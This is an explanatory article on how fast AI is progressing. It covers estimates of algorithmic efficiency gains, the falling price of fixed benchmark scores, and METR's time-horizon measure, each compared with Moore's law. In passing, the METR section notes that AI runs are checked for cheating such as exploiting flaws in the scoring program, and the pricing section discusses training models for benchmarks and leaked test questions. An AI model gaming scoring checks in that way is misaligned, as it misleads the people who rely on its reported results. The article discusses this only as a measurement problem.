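Ho and colleagues estimated a total gain of about 22,000-fold by extending the trend from 2014 to 2023, while physical training compute grew about a million-fold. The estimate is sensitive to the halving time, since shortening it from 8.4 to 7.5 months roughly triples the nine-year gain, from about 7,400-fold to about 22,000-fold. They also noted that no two models in their data showed a gain of even 10,000-fold.

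### Newer estimates

Later estimates differ even more, partly because they measure different things. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) uses the prices charged for running open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because competition should keep those prices close to cost. After dividing out the effect of cheaper hardware, it finds a gain of about threefold a year in inference, whereas Ho and colleagues measured training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares both figures with a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. All three imply that the computing needed for the same result halves every six to eight months.

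Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that the same AI result needs about 2.5 times less computing each year, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 7.5 times. He pooled four estimates, giving half the weight to the inference figure. His sources differ by about a factor of ten.

Xiao, Cai and colleagues report a much faster rate in *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024), which Tsinghua University says became a cover article in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025. They define a model's capability density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its performance, divided by the number it actually has. A model with 2 billion parameters that performs like a reference model with 6 billion has a density of 3. Among 29 open models tested on five benchmarks, the highest density doubled every 3.3 months, or grew about 12-fold a year.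 They report that their own group's MiniCPM, released four months after Mistral-7B, matched its performance with 35% of the parameters.

Density counts parameters, not training compute. A developer can make a small model better by training it on far more text, which raises its density without saving any training compute. Density is therefore a better guide to the compute needed to run a model than to the compute needed to train it.

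The densing law also fails for some abilities, such as recalling facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested how many facts 100 open models could recall. If the law applied to facts, accuracy at a fixed model size would have risen by about 15 percentage points a year. It rose by less than 2 points, a change statistically indistinguishable from zero. Newer small models reason better than older ones, but they don't store more facts per parameter.

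The highest estimates come from recent models near the frontier. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that the training compute needed fell by a factor of 2 to 400 a year, with a median of about 10, but calls its method quite unreliable because it has so few data points. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, draws lines through the most compute-efficient models at each capability level and estimates a yearly reduction by a factor of 16 to 60.

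A reader on the forum LessWrong, where *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* also appeared, objected that this result came mainly from two models, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3. Their developers are widely believed to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms, so almost any later model would look like a large improvement. The reader accepted that models that catch up with such a system really do take much less compute to train. The disagreement is over whether that should count as the pace of algorithmic progress.

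Anson Ho, a lead author of the 2024 study, surveyed the published estimates in February 2026 in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Including error bars, the estimates ranged from 1.1 to 300 times less computing each year. His own best guess was 10 times, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. His guess is higher than his earlier estimate partly because it includes post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason through problems.

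The NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible, offers a rare controlled measurement because entrants all use the same data and eight identical chips. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates from the speedrun's records that the operations needed fell 1.6-fold a year between 2019 and 2026. Adding rough figures for better data and better use of data raises the estimate to about 2.2-fold a year.

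| What stays fixed | Growth in efficiency per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's law, for comparison | 1.41 times | 24 months |
| Loss of a small language model, same data, 2019–2026 | 1.6 times | 17 months |
| AlexNet's accuracy on images, 2012–2019 | 1.7 times | 16 months |
| Four estimates pooled | 2.5 times (1.5 to 7.5) | 9 months |
| Prediction of the next word, 2012–2023 | 2.7 times (1.8 to 6.3) | 8.4 months |
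| Benchmark scores of open models, from inference prices | 3 times | 7.6 months |
| Overall capability, including post-training (best guess) | 10 times (2 to 50) | 3.6 months |
| Benchmark scores, counting parameters | 12 times | 3.3 months |

All of the central estimates are faster than Moore's law, but the differences between them have a large effect on the growth of effective compute. If training compute grows fivefold a year, effective compute grows eightfold a year with a 1.6-fold yearly efficiency gain and fiftyfold with a tenfold gain.

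### Where the large gains come from

Ho pointed out that the high estimates are hard to reconcile with how little the models have changed. OpenAI's GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency had improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, yet the two share the same basic design.

Better data could explain part of this. Developers now filter their training text heavily and add text written by other models. They also use distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of Google's BERT model with 3% of the training compute. However, the 3% doesn't include the compute used to train BERT itself.

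The other explanation is scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. Together, the innovations made training only 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying their separate gains would give 21.7, so the gains overlap.

The transformer, a 2017 network design that underlies most current language models, saved much more compute as models grew. It replaced the LSTM, which reads text one word at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend to the compute of notable models in 2023 and got a factor of about 350. Including a better balance between model size and training text, plus smaller innovations, gave a total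 reduction in compute of 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year since 2012. The transformer and the rebalancing account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale.

Suppose developers keep using the same transformer design and increase only its training compute, by about fourfold a year. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its efficiency relative to an LSTM would seem to rise 63% a year, because its advantage widens with scale. Relative to an ordinary transformer, its efficiency would not rise at all. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that one old invention can look like a stream of new ones as its advantage widens.

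Small developers also gain much less from algorithmic progress. For training runs of about 10¹⁶ operations, which are tiny by current standards, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of better algorithms might have brought only a 20-fold gain, compared with 32-fold from Moore's law. Algorithms may therefore improve faster than chips only for developers who train large models.

Ho found this argument persuasive but not decisive. The experiments did not test better data and used less than 10¹⁷ operations for the LSTMs, and the conclusion extrapolates about five orders of magnitude beyond that. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer and the rebalancing still explain most of the gain if the measured gap between the two designs is a quarter larger or smaller. Gundlach's total is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had extrapolated, so innovations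 that Gundlach's team did not study may explain some of the difference.

### Compute for experiments

Some evidence supports Brundage's point that researchers need compute to find better algorithms. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review in which University of Chicago researchers found that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate. One reason to expect this is that the transformer's advantage looks modest at a small scale, so a team without much compute might have dropped the design.

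A slowdown in chips or spending could therefore slow both factors of effective compute. This dependence also makes past data harder to interpret. Training compute and algorithms improved over the same years, and the companies with the most compute may also have had the best algorithms. Ho and colleagues assumed that algorithms improve only with time and are equally good at every company. Ho now accepts the economist Parker Whitfill's criticism that, because of this assumption, the true rate of algorithmic progress could be up to nine times slower than estimated.

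The evidence on how much experiments limit progress is mixed. Tadepalli cites a study by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu that measured how easily AI companies can replace compute with researchers. They found that the two were good substitutes when they counted all research compute, but that extra researchers could not make up for missing compute at all when they counted only experiments at the scale of the largest models.

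Ho's main reply is that capabilities kept improving in the year before his survey, even though training compute did not grow much. He thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does. The speedrun also shows that algorithms can improve without larger models. Its entrants kept the model size fixed and still cut the compute needed by more than Moore's law would have. But they were tuning their programs to one small target, and the competition's founder expects that some of their methods won't work on larger models.

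## The falling price of a fixed level of AI performance

Better chips and better algorithms both lower the price buyers pay for AI. Price also allows a more direct comparison with hardware than most measures of AI, because researchers can find out what the same service cost at two dates. That service is a fixed number of operations for a chip and a fixed benchmark score for AI.

Businesses usually rent a model through an API, which connects their software to the provider's computers, and pay for each token they send or receive. Token prices alone are a poor guide to the price of performance, because a token from a better model is worth more. According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a million tokens cost $60 with OpenAI's GPT-3 in June 2020 and $0.10 with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025. That 600-fold fall, or 3.9-fold a year, understates the change because Gemini 2.0 Flash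 is far more capable than GPT-3.

### The price of thought

The 13-fold yearly fall that Tom's Hardware reported comes from *The Plunging Price of Thought*, a study Luke Emberson and David Roodman published with Epoch AI in September 2026. Roodman and Bye (2026) summarise it in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, where "price of thought" means the cost for an AI system to reach a particular benchmark score.

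Emberson and Roodman used five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. Tom's Hardware names four of them: GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam with PhD-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology; OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice problems for an American mathematics competition; FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems; and a set of chess puzzles. For each score on each benchmark, the researchers looked for the cheapest model that could reach it at each date.

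Emberson and Roodman compared the cost per question, which is the number of tokens a model uses multiplied by the price of each token. This matters because many recent models work through a problem at length before they answer, and the customer pays for those tokens too. If a provider halves its token price but the new model writes ten times as many tokens, each answer costs five times as much. Many models also let the user choose how long they work on a problem. According to Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), the method covers these settings too, so a strong model on a low setting can be the cheapest way to reach a score.

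The price of a given score fell by 47% a quarter, which leaves about 8% of the original price after a year. The detailed data begin in 2023, but Roodman and Bye say that coarser evidence suggests a similar rate since November 2021, when OpenAI made GPT-3 fully available. Five years at that pace would make the same score about 370,000 times cheaper.

Prices fell 39–43% a quarter on game-based puzzles, a 7- to 10-fold drop per year, and 50–52% a quarter on mathematics, a 16- to 19-fold drop per year. Tom's Hardware reports that costs on FrontierMath barely moved between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in mid-2026.

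In one of Roodman and Bye's examples, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond in 2025 for about $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for about $0.0004 a question, about 1/725 of the price. This is equivalent to the price falling by a factor of about 80 per year, much faster than the average.

Part of that fall may come from a price cut rather than a better model. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% in the summer of 2026, from $1 to $0.20 per million input tokens, and that the other two largest AI companies cut prices within weeks. If the $0.0004 figure reflects the lower price, the cut accounts for a factor of five, and the fall without it would be 145-fold.

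The other reason the example is so steep is that o3's price was still new. When a model first reaches a performance level, the price of that level falls 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later it falls 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability, until competition and better technology bring the price down. This slowdown in price declines depends on how old a performance level is, so it would occur even if companies kept reaching new levels at a steady rate. It doesn't necessarily mean that AI progress is slowing, a possibility Tom's Hardware raises.

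The 13-fold figure is therefore an average over performance levels of different ages. Companies can expect the price of matching last month's best result to fall much faster than the price of matching a two-year-old result, but even the slower fall is well ahead of Moore's law.

### Six times faster than compute

Roodman and Bye write that the price of AI has fallen six times faster than the price of compute. Compute became about 1.51 times cheaper a year in the historical series behind this comparison. Dividing 13 by 1.51 gives 8.6, so the "six" is not a ratio of yearly factors. It is a ratio of their logarithms:

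ln 13 / ln 1.51 = 2.565 / 0.412 ≈ 6.2

This ratio is the number of times the price of AI halves for each halving in the price of compute. At these rates, the price of AI halves every 3.2 months and the price of compute every 20 months. A price falling at AI's pace would drop as much in ten years as one falling at compute's pace would in 62 years, more than a hundred-billion-fold.

The ratios for the other technologies work the same way, so readers can calculate each technology's approximate yearly rate from its published ratio.

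| Technology | Period | Times cheaper per year | Price halves every | AI's relative pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI at a fixed benchmark score | about 5 years to 2026 | 13 | 3.2 months | 1 |
| DNA sequencing | just over 20 years | 1.9 | 13 months | 4 times as fast |
| Compute | 1940–2001 | 1.5 | 20 months | 6 times as fast |
| Lithium batteries | 1991–2024 | 1.15 | 4.9 years | 18 times as fast |
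| Electricity | the century to 1973 | 1.05 | 15 years | 54 times as fast |

The compute series ends in 2001, before clock speeds stalled. Extending it would probably not make compute compare much better. Epoch AI's estimate for recent AI chips, 1.49-fold a year, gives a ratio of 6.4 instead of 6.2. Moore's law, at 1.41-fold a year, gives 7.4, and the 21% a year that Grace found for general hardware in 2017 gives about 13. The electricity series also stops before solar power became cheap, as Tom's Hardware points out.

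A bigger problem is that the periods differ in length. The AI series covers about five years, and Epoch AI measured only about three of them in detail. The figures for the other technologies are averages over two decades to a century, which include slow stretches. AI prices may be in an unusually fast stretch, so a stricter test would compare them with the fastest five years in the history of each technology.

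Cheaper chips are one reason AI gets cheaper, but a 1.5-fold yearly gain accounts for only about 16% of a 13-fold yearly fall in price, measured on a logarithmic scale. Adding the threefold yearly gain from algorithms that Gundlach and colleagues estimated still leaves a factor of roughly 2.9 a year unexplained, though this figure combines studies of different models and years. Possible reasons for the rest include thinner profit margins and training aimed at the benchmarks themselves.

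*The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, finds that the price of intelligence has fallen roughly a thousandfold, using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. A German newsletter post, *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, quotes the paper's historical comparisons. Moore's law cut the cost of computing about a hundredfold per decade, and AI prices fell further than that in two years. Prices have also collapsed for reasons other than technology. Deregulation in the 1990s cut the price of a long-distance phone call by about 90% over 15 years, or about 1.17-fold a year, which is close to the rate for lithium batteries.

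### Why estimates differ

Epoch AI had published a much wider range in March 2025. Across six benchmarks, it found that the price of matching an earlier model's score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the score. The price of matching GPT-4's performance on PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 per year.

Such figures depend heavily on how they are calculated. In March 2023, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens and answered 33% of the GPQA Diamond questions correctly. By December 2024, Microsoft's Phi 4 scored higher for $0.12 per million tokens. The first and last prices imply a fall of about 27 times a year, while a trend line through all six record-setting prices gives the published figure of 40 times.

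The figure of 900 appears to come from a much shorter period. The steepest trend in the data is in the price of matching GPT-4o's score on the same exam, which fell from $7.50 to $0.12 in seven months. That trend is based on only four models. Stating this 62-fold fall as a yearly rate assumes that it would have continued at the same pace for another five months. Epoch AI itself warned that the fastest falls were all recent and might not last.

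Gundlach and colleagues found a fall of roughly 5 to 10 times a year. They multiplied the tokens that each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price available at the time, taken from archived web pages from April 2024 to November 2025. They then estimated how that cost changed over time after allowing for differences in score. Their main estimates use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price:

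- On GPQA Diamond, costs fell 5.3 times a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.4 to 11.5.
- On OTIS Mock AIME, they fell 11.7 times a year (5.3 to 25.9).
- On SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real software bugs, they fell 4.7 times a year, but with an interval from 0.7 to 32. A factor below 1 is a price rise, so these data cannot rule one out.

Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their figures are lower than Epoch AI's 2025 range. They measured the cost of running a whole benchmark instead of the price per token, they left out the earliest years of the market, and they had almost ten times as many models per benchmark. The first reason may matter less than the other two. Epoch AI wrote in a method note, quoted by the blog Simian Words, that the cost of running its benchmarks had fallen about as fast as token prices. In the trend where they differed most, out of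 six, the two fell by factors of 200 and 400 a year.

How recently a performance level was first reached probably explains much of the remaining difference between studies. When Gundlach's team split the GPQA Diamond results by score, the cost of the highest band fell by a factor of 31 a year and that of the lowest by a factor of only 1.7. Emberson and Roodman also found a faster fall for newer levels than for older ones. A study that mostly tracks newly reached scores will therefore report a faster fall than one that mixes old and new.

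Zhu estimated the slowest decline. Emberson and Roodman followed the cheapest model at each level, while Zhu built a price index for the whole market, like those that statistical agencies use to adjust economic figures. Zhu collected 21,024 posted prices, scored each model's capability using many benchmarks, and estimated how the token price changed for models of equal capability. That price fell 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. At that rate, AI gets about 1.7 times cheaper each year, not much faster than chips do.

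| What researchers tracked | Period | Times cheaper per year |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest token price at a fixed score, six benchmarks | late 2021 to early 2025 | 9 to 900 |
| Lowest cost per question at a fixed score, five benchmarks | 2023 to 2026 | 13 (from 75 for new levels to 4.7 after two years) |
| Cost of running a benchmark, allowing for score | April 2024 to November 2025 | about 5 to 10 |
| Typical token price, allowing for capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 (1.1 to 2.4) |
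| Moore's law, for comparison | | 1.41 |

Providers rarely cut the price of a model already on sale. Zhu found that the prices of existing models fell only 7% a year, so the decline came from new models that offered more capability at similar prices. Half the total fall came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The index did not fall in the first seven months of 2026.

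Both results can be true. A customer who always switches to the cheapest model that can do the job may see the price fall 13-fold a year, while the typical model on the market gets cheaper for its quality much more slowly. The cheapest-model figure better reflects what technology makes possible, and the index is closer to what buyers face if they choose among all models. Still, the gap is large. In Zhu's data, the lowest token price among models above the median capability of January 2025 fell only 37% a year.

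### Selling at a loss

AI prices could also fall because investors cover part of the cost. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr argued that AI companies have had unusually large backing from investors and that the curve would be much flatter if Epoch AI added the companies' losses to their prices.

The evidence for subsidies is strongest for monthly subscriptions. According to Arize, which sells AI monitoring software, the research firm SemiAnalysis bought every consumer plan and ran it to its weekly limit. The usage allowed by a $200 ChatGPT plan would cost up to $14,000 a month at API prices. But SemiAnalysis also estimates that serving a model costs about a quarter of the API list price. If that is right, providers lose money on their heaviest subscribers but earn a healthy margin over running costs on the API. The main price studies use API prices. Those prices must also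 help pay for training and staff, so a company can still lose money overall even if it charges more for each token than the token costs to serve.

A subsidy also distorts a trend only if it grows. If providers had covered their costs in 2023 and now charged a quarter of them, the true cost would have fallen by a factor of about 8 a year over three years instead of 13. That would still be five times as fast as compute on the logarithmic measure.

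Shrinking margins are probably a bigger source of error than subsidies. Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models, whose prices should stay closer to cost. The price of a given OTIS Mock AIME score fell 4.7 times a year among these models, compared with 11.7 times among all models. On GPQA Diamond the difference was much smaller, 4.6 against 5.3. The cost of producing a given result may therefore be falling closer to 5 times a year than 13. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* similarly argues that if companies charge a scarcity premium for new abilities, falling prices do not prove that costs are falling as fast.

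### Training for the test

Developers can train a small, cheap model to do well on well-known benchmarks without making it equally good at other work. The price of a given score then falls faster than the price of the ability it is meant to measure. Emberson and Roodman included some tests with randomised elements, which are harder to prepare for. Tom's Hardware reports that prices fell faster on the tests without randomised elements, which suggests that some of the measured fall comes from training for benchmarks. Such training cannot explain the whole fall, since prices fell sevenfold a year even on the slowest of the five benchmarks.

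Zhu tested the problem more formally, checking nine of the ten benchmarks that link older and newer models on the capability scale; the tenth could not be checked. The test looked for signs that models released in different years scored differently for reasons other than capability. Six benchmarks showed such signs, as would happen if their questions had leaked into training data. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of the models, but it reduced the estimated yearly price fall from 40% to 29%, and the interval around the new estimate included zero. A 29% yearly fall would match the pace of Moore's law.

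The ranking held up because a leaked benchmark can exaggerate how much better new models are without changing which ones are better. A price index, however, depends on the size of the improvement. If a new model is only slightly better than an old one at the same price, the price of capability has barely fallen.

### The price of finished work

A benchmark question is finished once the model answers it, and the correct answer is already known. In ordinary work, people also pay for failed attempts, the software around the model and someone to check the result. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article called this the price of trust and expected it to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year.

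Suppose a report costs $1 in AI fees and $9 in a person's time to check it. If the AI becomes 13 times cheaper, the total falls 9%, from $10 to about $9.08. The total stays close to the cost of human checking until AI can do the checking or its work is reliable enough to need less checking.

Researchers have not yet measured the price of a completed task well. Zhu tried to, but could not establish that it had fallen, because every interval included zero. Zhu applied token counts from a single measurement in mid-2026 to all earlier months, and the data covered only 14 of the 87 models that set price records in Emberson and Roodman's study. The result therefore doesn't contradict theirs.

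### The cost of the best result

While a fixed score gets cheaper, the best available score often gets more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the best model on their three benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold per year. Newer models can get better results by working longer on each question, but a small improvement can take much more work. If tokens become 10 times cheaper but the next gain needs 100 times as many, the record costs 10 times as much. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running o3 at its highest setting on ARC-AGI, a test of visual reasoning puzzles.

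Some apparent progress on benchmarks comes from higher spending. Among the models that offered the best value on GPQA Diamond, scores improved only about half as fast when Gundlach's team held the cost of running the benchmark constant. The effect was much smaller for mathematics and software. Across all the models in their data, the cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose.

Buyers seem to spend much of the saving on better models. Demirer and colleagues, as quoted in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, found that the average price companies paid per token stayed fairly stable because companies moved to more capable models as prices fell. Weighted by use, the median model's score on the researchers' intelligence scale rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025. Personal computers showed a similar pattern for decades, with modest price cuts and much larger gains in speed.

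The rising cost of the best results matters more the longer they stay expensive. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that running costs are a lasting burden, because a developer pays for training once but pays for inference every time someone uses the model. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls so fast that the burden may be temporary. By Emberson and Roodman's figures for newly reached levels, a result that costs $3,000 today would cost about $40 in a year.

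## Length of task as a measure of AI progress

Benchmark scores, unlike prices, have no common unit, so it is hard to say how much harder one exam is than another. METR, a nonprofit research institute in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, avoids this problem by measuring a task's difficulty by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The seven-month doubling that O'Neill and colleagues cited comes from METR, and The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* presents METR's chart as the current boom's exponential curve, alongside Moore's law.

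### From timed tasks to a time horizon

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them as they complete tasks as quickly as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these professionals generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. If nobody has completed a task under timed conditions, a researcher estimates its length.

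The tasks take a person from a few seconds to about 30 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives examples. The easiest are simple questions about a programming language. Speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes about eight hours, and fixing the control software of a four-wheeled robot so that it follows curved paths despite slipping wheels takes about 30.

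METR next runs an AI model on the same tasks, usually six to eight times each, using software that lets the model write and run programs. Each attempt either passes or fails, and staff check suspicious passes for cheating, such as exploiting a flaw in the scoring program.

METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from near 100% for very short tasks to near zero for very long ones:

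p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵝ)

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly p drops as tasks get longer. METR estimates h and β separately for each model, choosing the values that make the observed passes and failures most likely. It also gives less weight to tasks that resemble each other, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones (METR, 2026).

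Suppose an invented model makes 30 attempts at each of five tasks:

| Time a skilled person needs | Successes in 30 attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 24 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 20 | 67% |
| 2 hours | 15 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 10 | 33% |
| 8 hours | 6 | 20% |

A curve with h = 2 hours and β = 1 fits these results exactly. For the eight-hour task, for example, t/h is 4, so p is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. The 50% horizon is h, or two hours. The horizon at any other success rate p is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β). At 80%, that is 2 hours × 1/4, or 30 minutes.

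If a model released seven months later passed half its attempts at the four-hour task, the horizon would have doubled in that time. METR finds the long-run trend by plotting the leading models' horizons on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fitting a straight line.

In January 2026 METR published a note in which Thomas Kwa, who led the original study, responded to misinterpretations of the time-horizon measure and explained its limitations. METR's method page also addresses common misinterpretations. A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and AI agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The people METR times are new to each task, like a freelancer on the first day of a job. An employee who knew the project would often finish sooner, so an AI with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily do whatever an experienced employee does in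 two hours. Solving a thousand one-hour problems does not count as a 1,000-hour task, because many people or AI agents could split the work between them.

### Doubling times since 2019

METR published its first estimates in March 2025, using 170 tasks and models released since 2019. The horizon had grown from about two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 to about an hour for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, doubling roughly every seven months, or growing about 3.3-fold a year.

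METR's revised task set, released in January 2026, has 228 tasks, including 31 that take a person eight hours or more, up from 14 (METR, 2026). The trend since 2019 hardly changed, with the length of task that AI can complete doubling every 196 days on either set, though METR had to reuse its old estimates for models from before 2023. The trend since 2023 became steeper, with a doubling every 131 days instead of 165.

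METR described the 21% drop in doubling time as 20% faster progress, but a drop of that size gives 26% more doublings a year and raises the yearly growth factor from 4.6 to 6.9. All of that increase came from changes in METR's method, mainly the new tasks. Two versions of GPT-4 scored 35% and 57% lower on the new set, while GPT-5 scored 55% higher, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks it probably drew the new tasks from a slightly different range of difficulty.

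For models released since 2024, the doubling time on the new tasks was 89 days, equivalent to about 17-fold growth a year. METR gave no confidence interval for this figure, which is based on few models over a short period.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, published by METR on 20 November 2026) gives the latest estimate, that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. It also reports that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Growth from one hour in early 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 is a little slower, at just under five doublings in about 20 months, or one about every four months. The tasks changed in between, so these endpoints are not strictly comparable.

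| METR's estimate | Models released | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| January 2026, old and new tasks combined | 2019 to late 2025 | 196 days (6.4 months) | 3.6 times |
| January 2026, new tasks | 2023 to late 2025 | 131 days (4.3 months) | 6.9 times (4.8 to 10.6) |
| January 2026, new tasks | 2024 to late 2025 | 89 days (2.9 months) | 17 times |
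| November 2026 | current trend | 3.6 months | 10 times |
| Moore's law, for comparison | | 24 months | 1.41 times |

Even the slowest of these rates is much faster than Moore's law. In the two years a transistor count takes to double, the time horizon would grow about 11-fold (3.4 doublings) at the March 2025 rate and about 100-fold (6.7 doublings) at the November 2026 rate.

### How wide the intervals are

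METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a time horizon of 12 hours. Lee notes that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein said of such measurements, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

The interval is so wide because Claude Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest tasks METR had. To place the 50% point, METR needs tasks a model mostly fails as well as tasks it mostly passes. None of its tasks took longer than about 30 hours, so the data did little to limit how far the curve could extend. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

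METR's estimates also depend on how it fits the curve. Until March 2026 its software included a penalty that made every curve slightly too shallow, and removing it lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The logistic curve is also sensitive to failures on very easy tasks. When METR replaced all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the changed record was strictly better. This happens because a few surprising failures on easy tasks make the curve shallower, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. Other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizon of recent models by up to 35%, and doubled the 80% horizon in some cases.

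The human times are also uncertain. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the January set and estimated the rest. It calculates that 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates are more likely to be too high, which inflates the horizons of the best models. METR's rough and very uncertain correction lowers Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 7.6.

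Longer tasks would narrow the intervals, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to do it.

Most of these errors affect the horizon more than its growth rate. If everyone METR timed took twice as long as a typical expert, every model's horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.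 METR's averages include only the people who succeeded at a task, and counting those who failed raised horizons by 28–47%.

The growth rate could still be biased if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people. Their times would make those tasks look shorter than they are, so the horizons of newer models would be too low compared with those of older ones. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

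### Success half the time

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar. In May 2026, METR had estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at around 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Some readers concluded that the tasks had become too easy for the model. Marcus replies that this was true only at 50%, and that the same tasks would still be hard enough at 80% or 95%. He argues that the main problem with generative AI is reliability, which a 50% threshold does not address.

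Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was 12 hours at a 50% success rate but about 1 hour 10 minutes at 80%. Extending its curve would put the 99% horizon at about 20 seconds. The data fall far short of supporting that figure, but it illustrates how a model can have a long 50% horizon and still be dependable only on much shorter tasks.

METR publishes the 80% horizon alongside the 50% one, but says it cannot measure a 99% horizon accurately. It would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a single broken task could distort the result. METR has found that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at very similar rates, and it expects higher thresholds to follow the same trend. Under its formula, horizons at all thresholds grow at the same rate if the slope β is the same for every model, because the ratio between any two thresholds' horizons is then constant. METR found that a version of the formula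 with one shared slope predicted results on unseen tasks better than its usual version. Marcus's objection is therefore strong against claims about what AI can be trusted to do now, but weaker against the growth rate on METR's own tasks.

A model's chance of success also varies widely among tasks about as long as its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always passed about a third, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knew which tasks belonged to which group could get a success rate well above 50% by choosing tasks accordingly.

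Marcus adds that the measure covers only software tasks, and that a 16-hour horizon doesn't show that a model can watch a new two-hour film and discuss it sensibly. METR agrees that the horizon is specific to its kinds of task. In follow-up work, it found similar exponential growth in other fields but very different starting levels, and it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

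### Tidy tasks

Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark provides almost no meaningful evidence about whether AI will replace workers. His first complaint is that the tasks are unrealistic. METR's original study listed several ways they differ from real work. A computer scores every task, so the goal has to be precise. The tasks require no collaboration, few penalize a single mistake, and the surroundings rarely change unless the AI changes them. METR also rated how messy each task was, meaning how much it resembled real work, and no model in the study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result.

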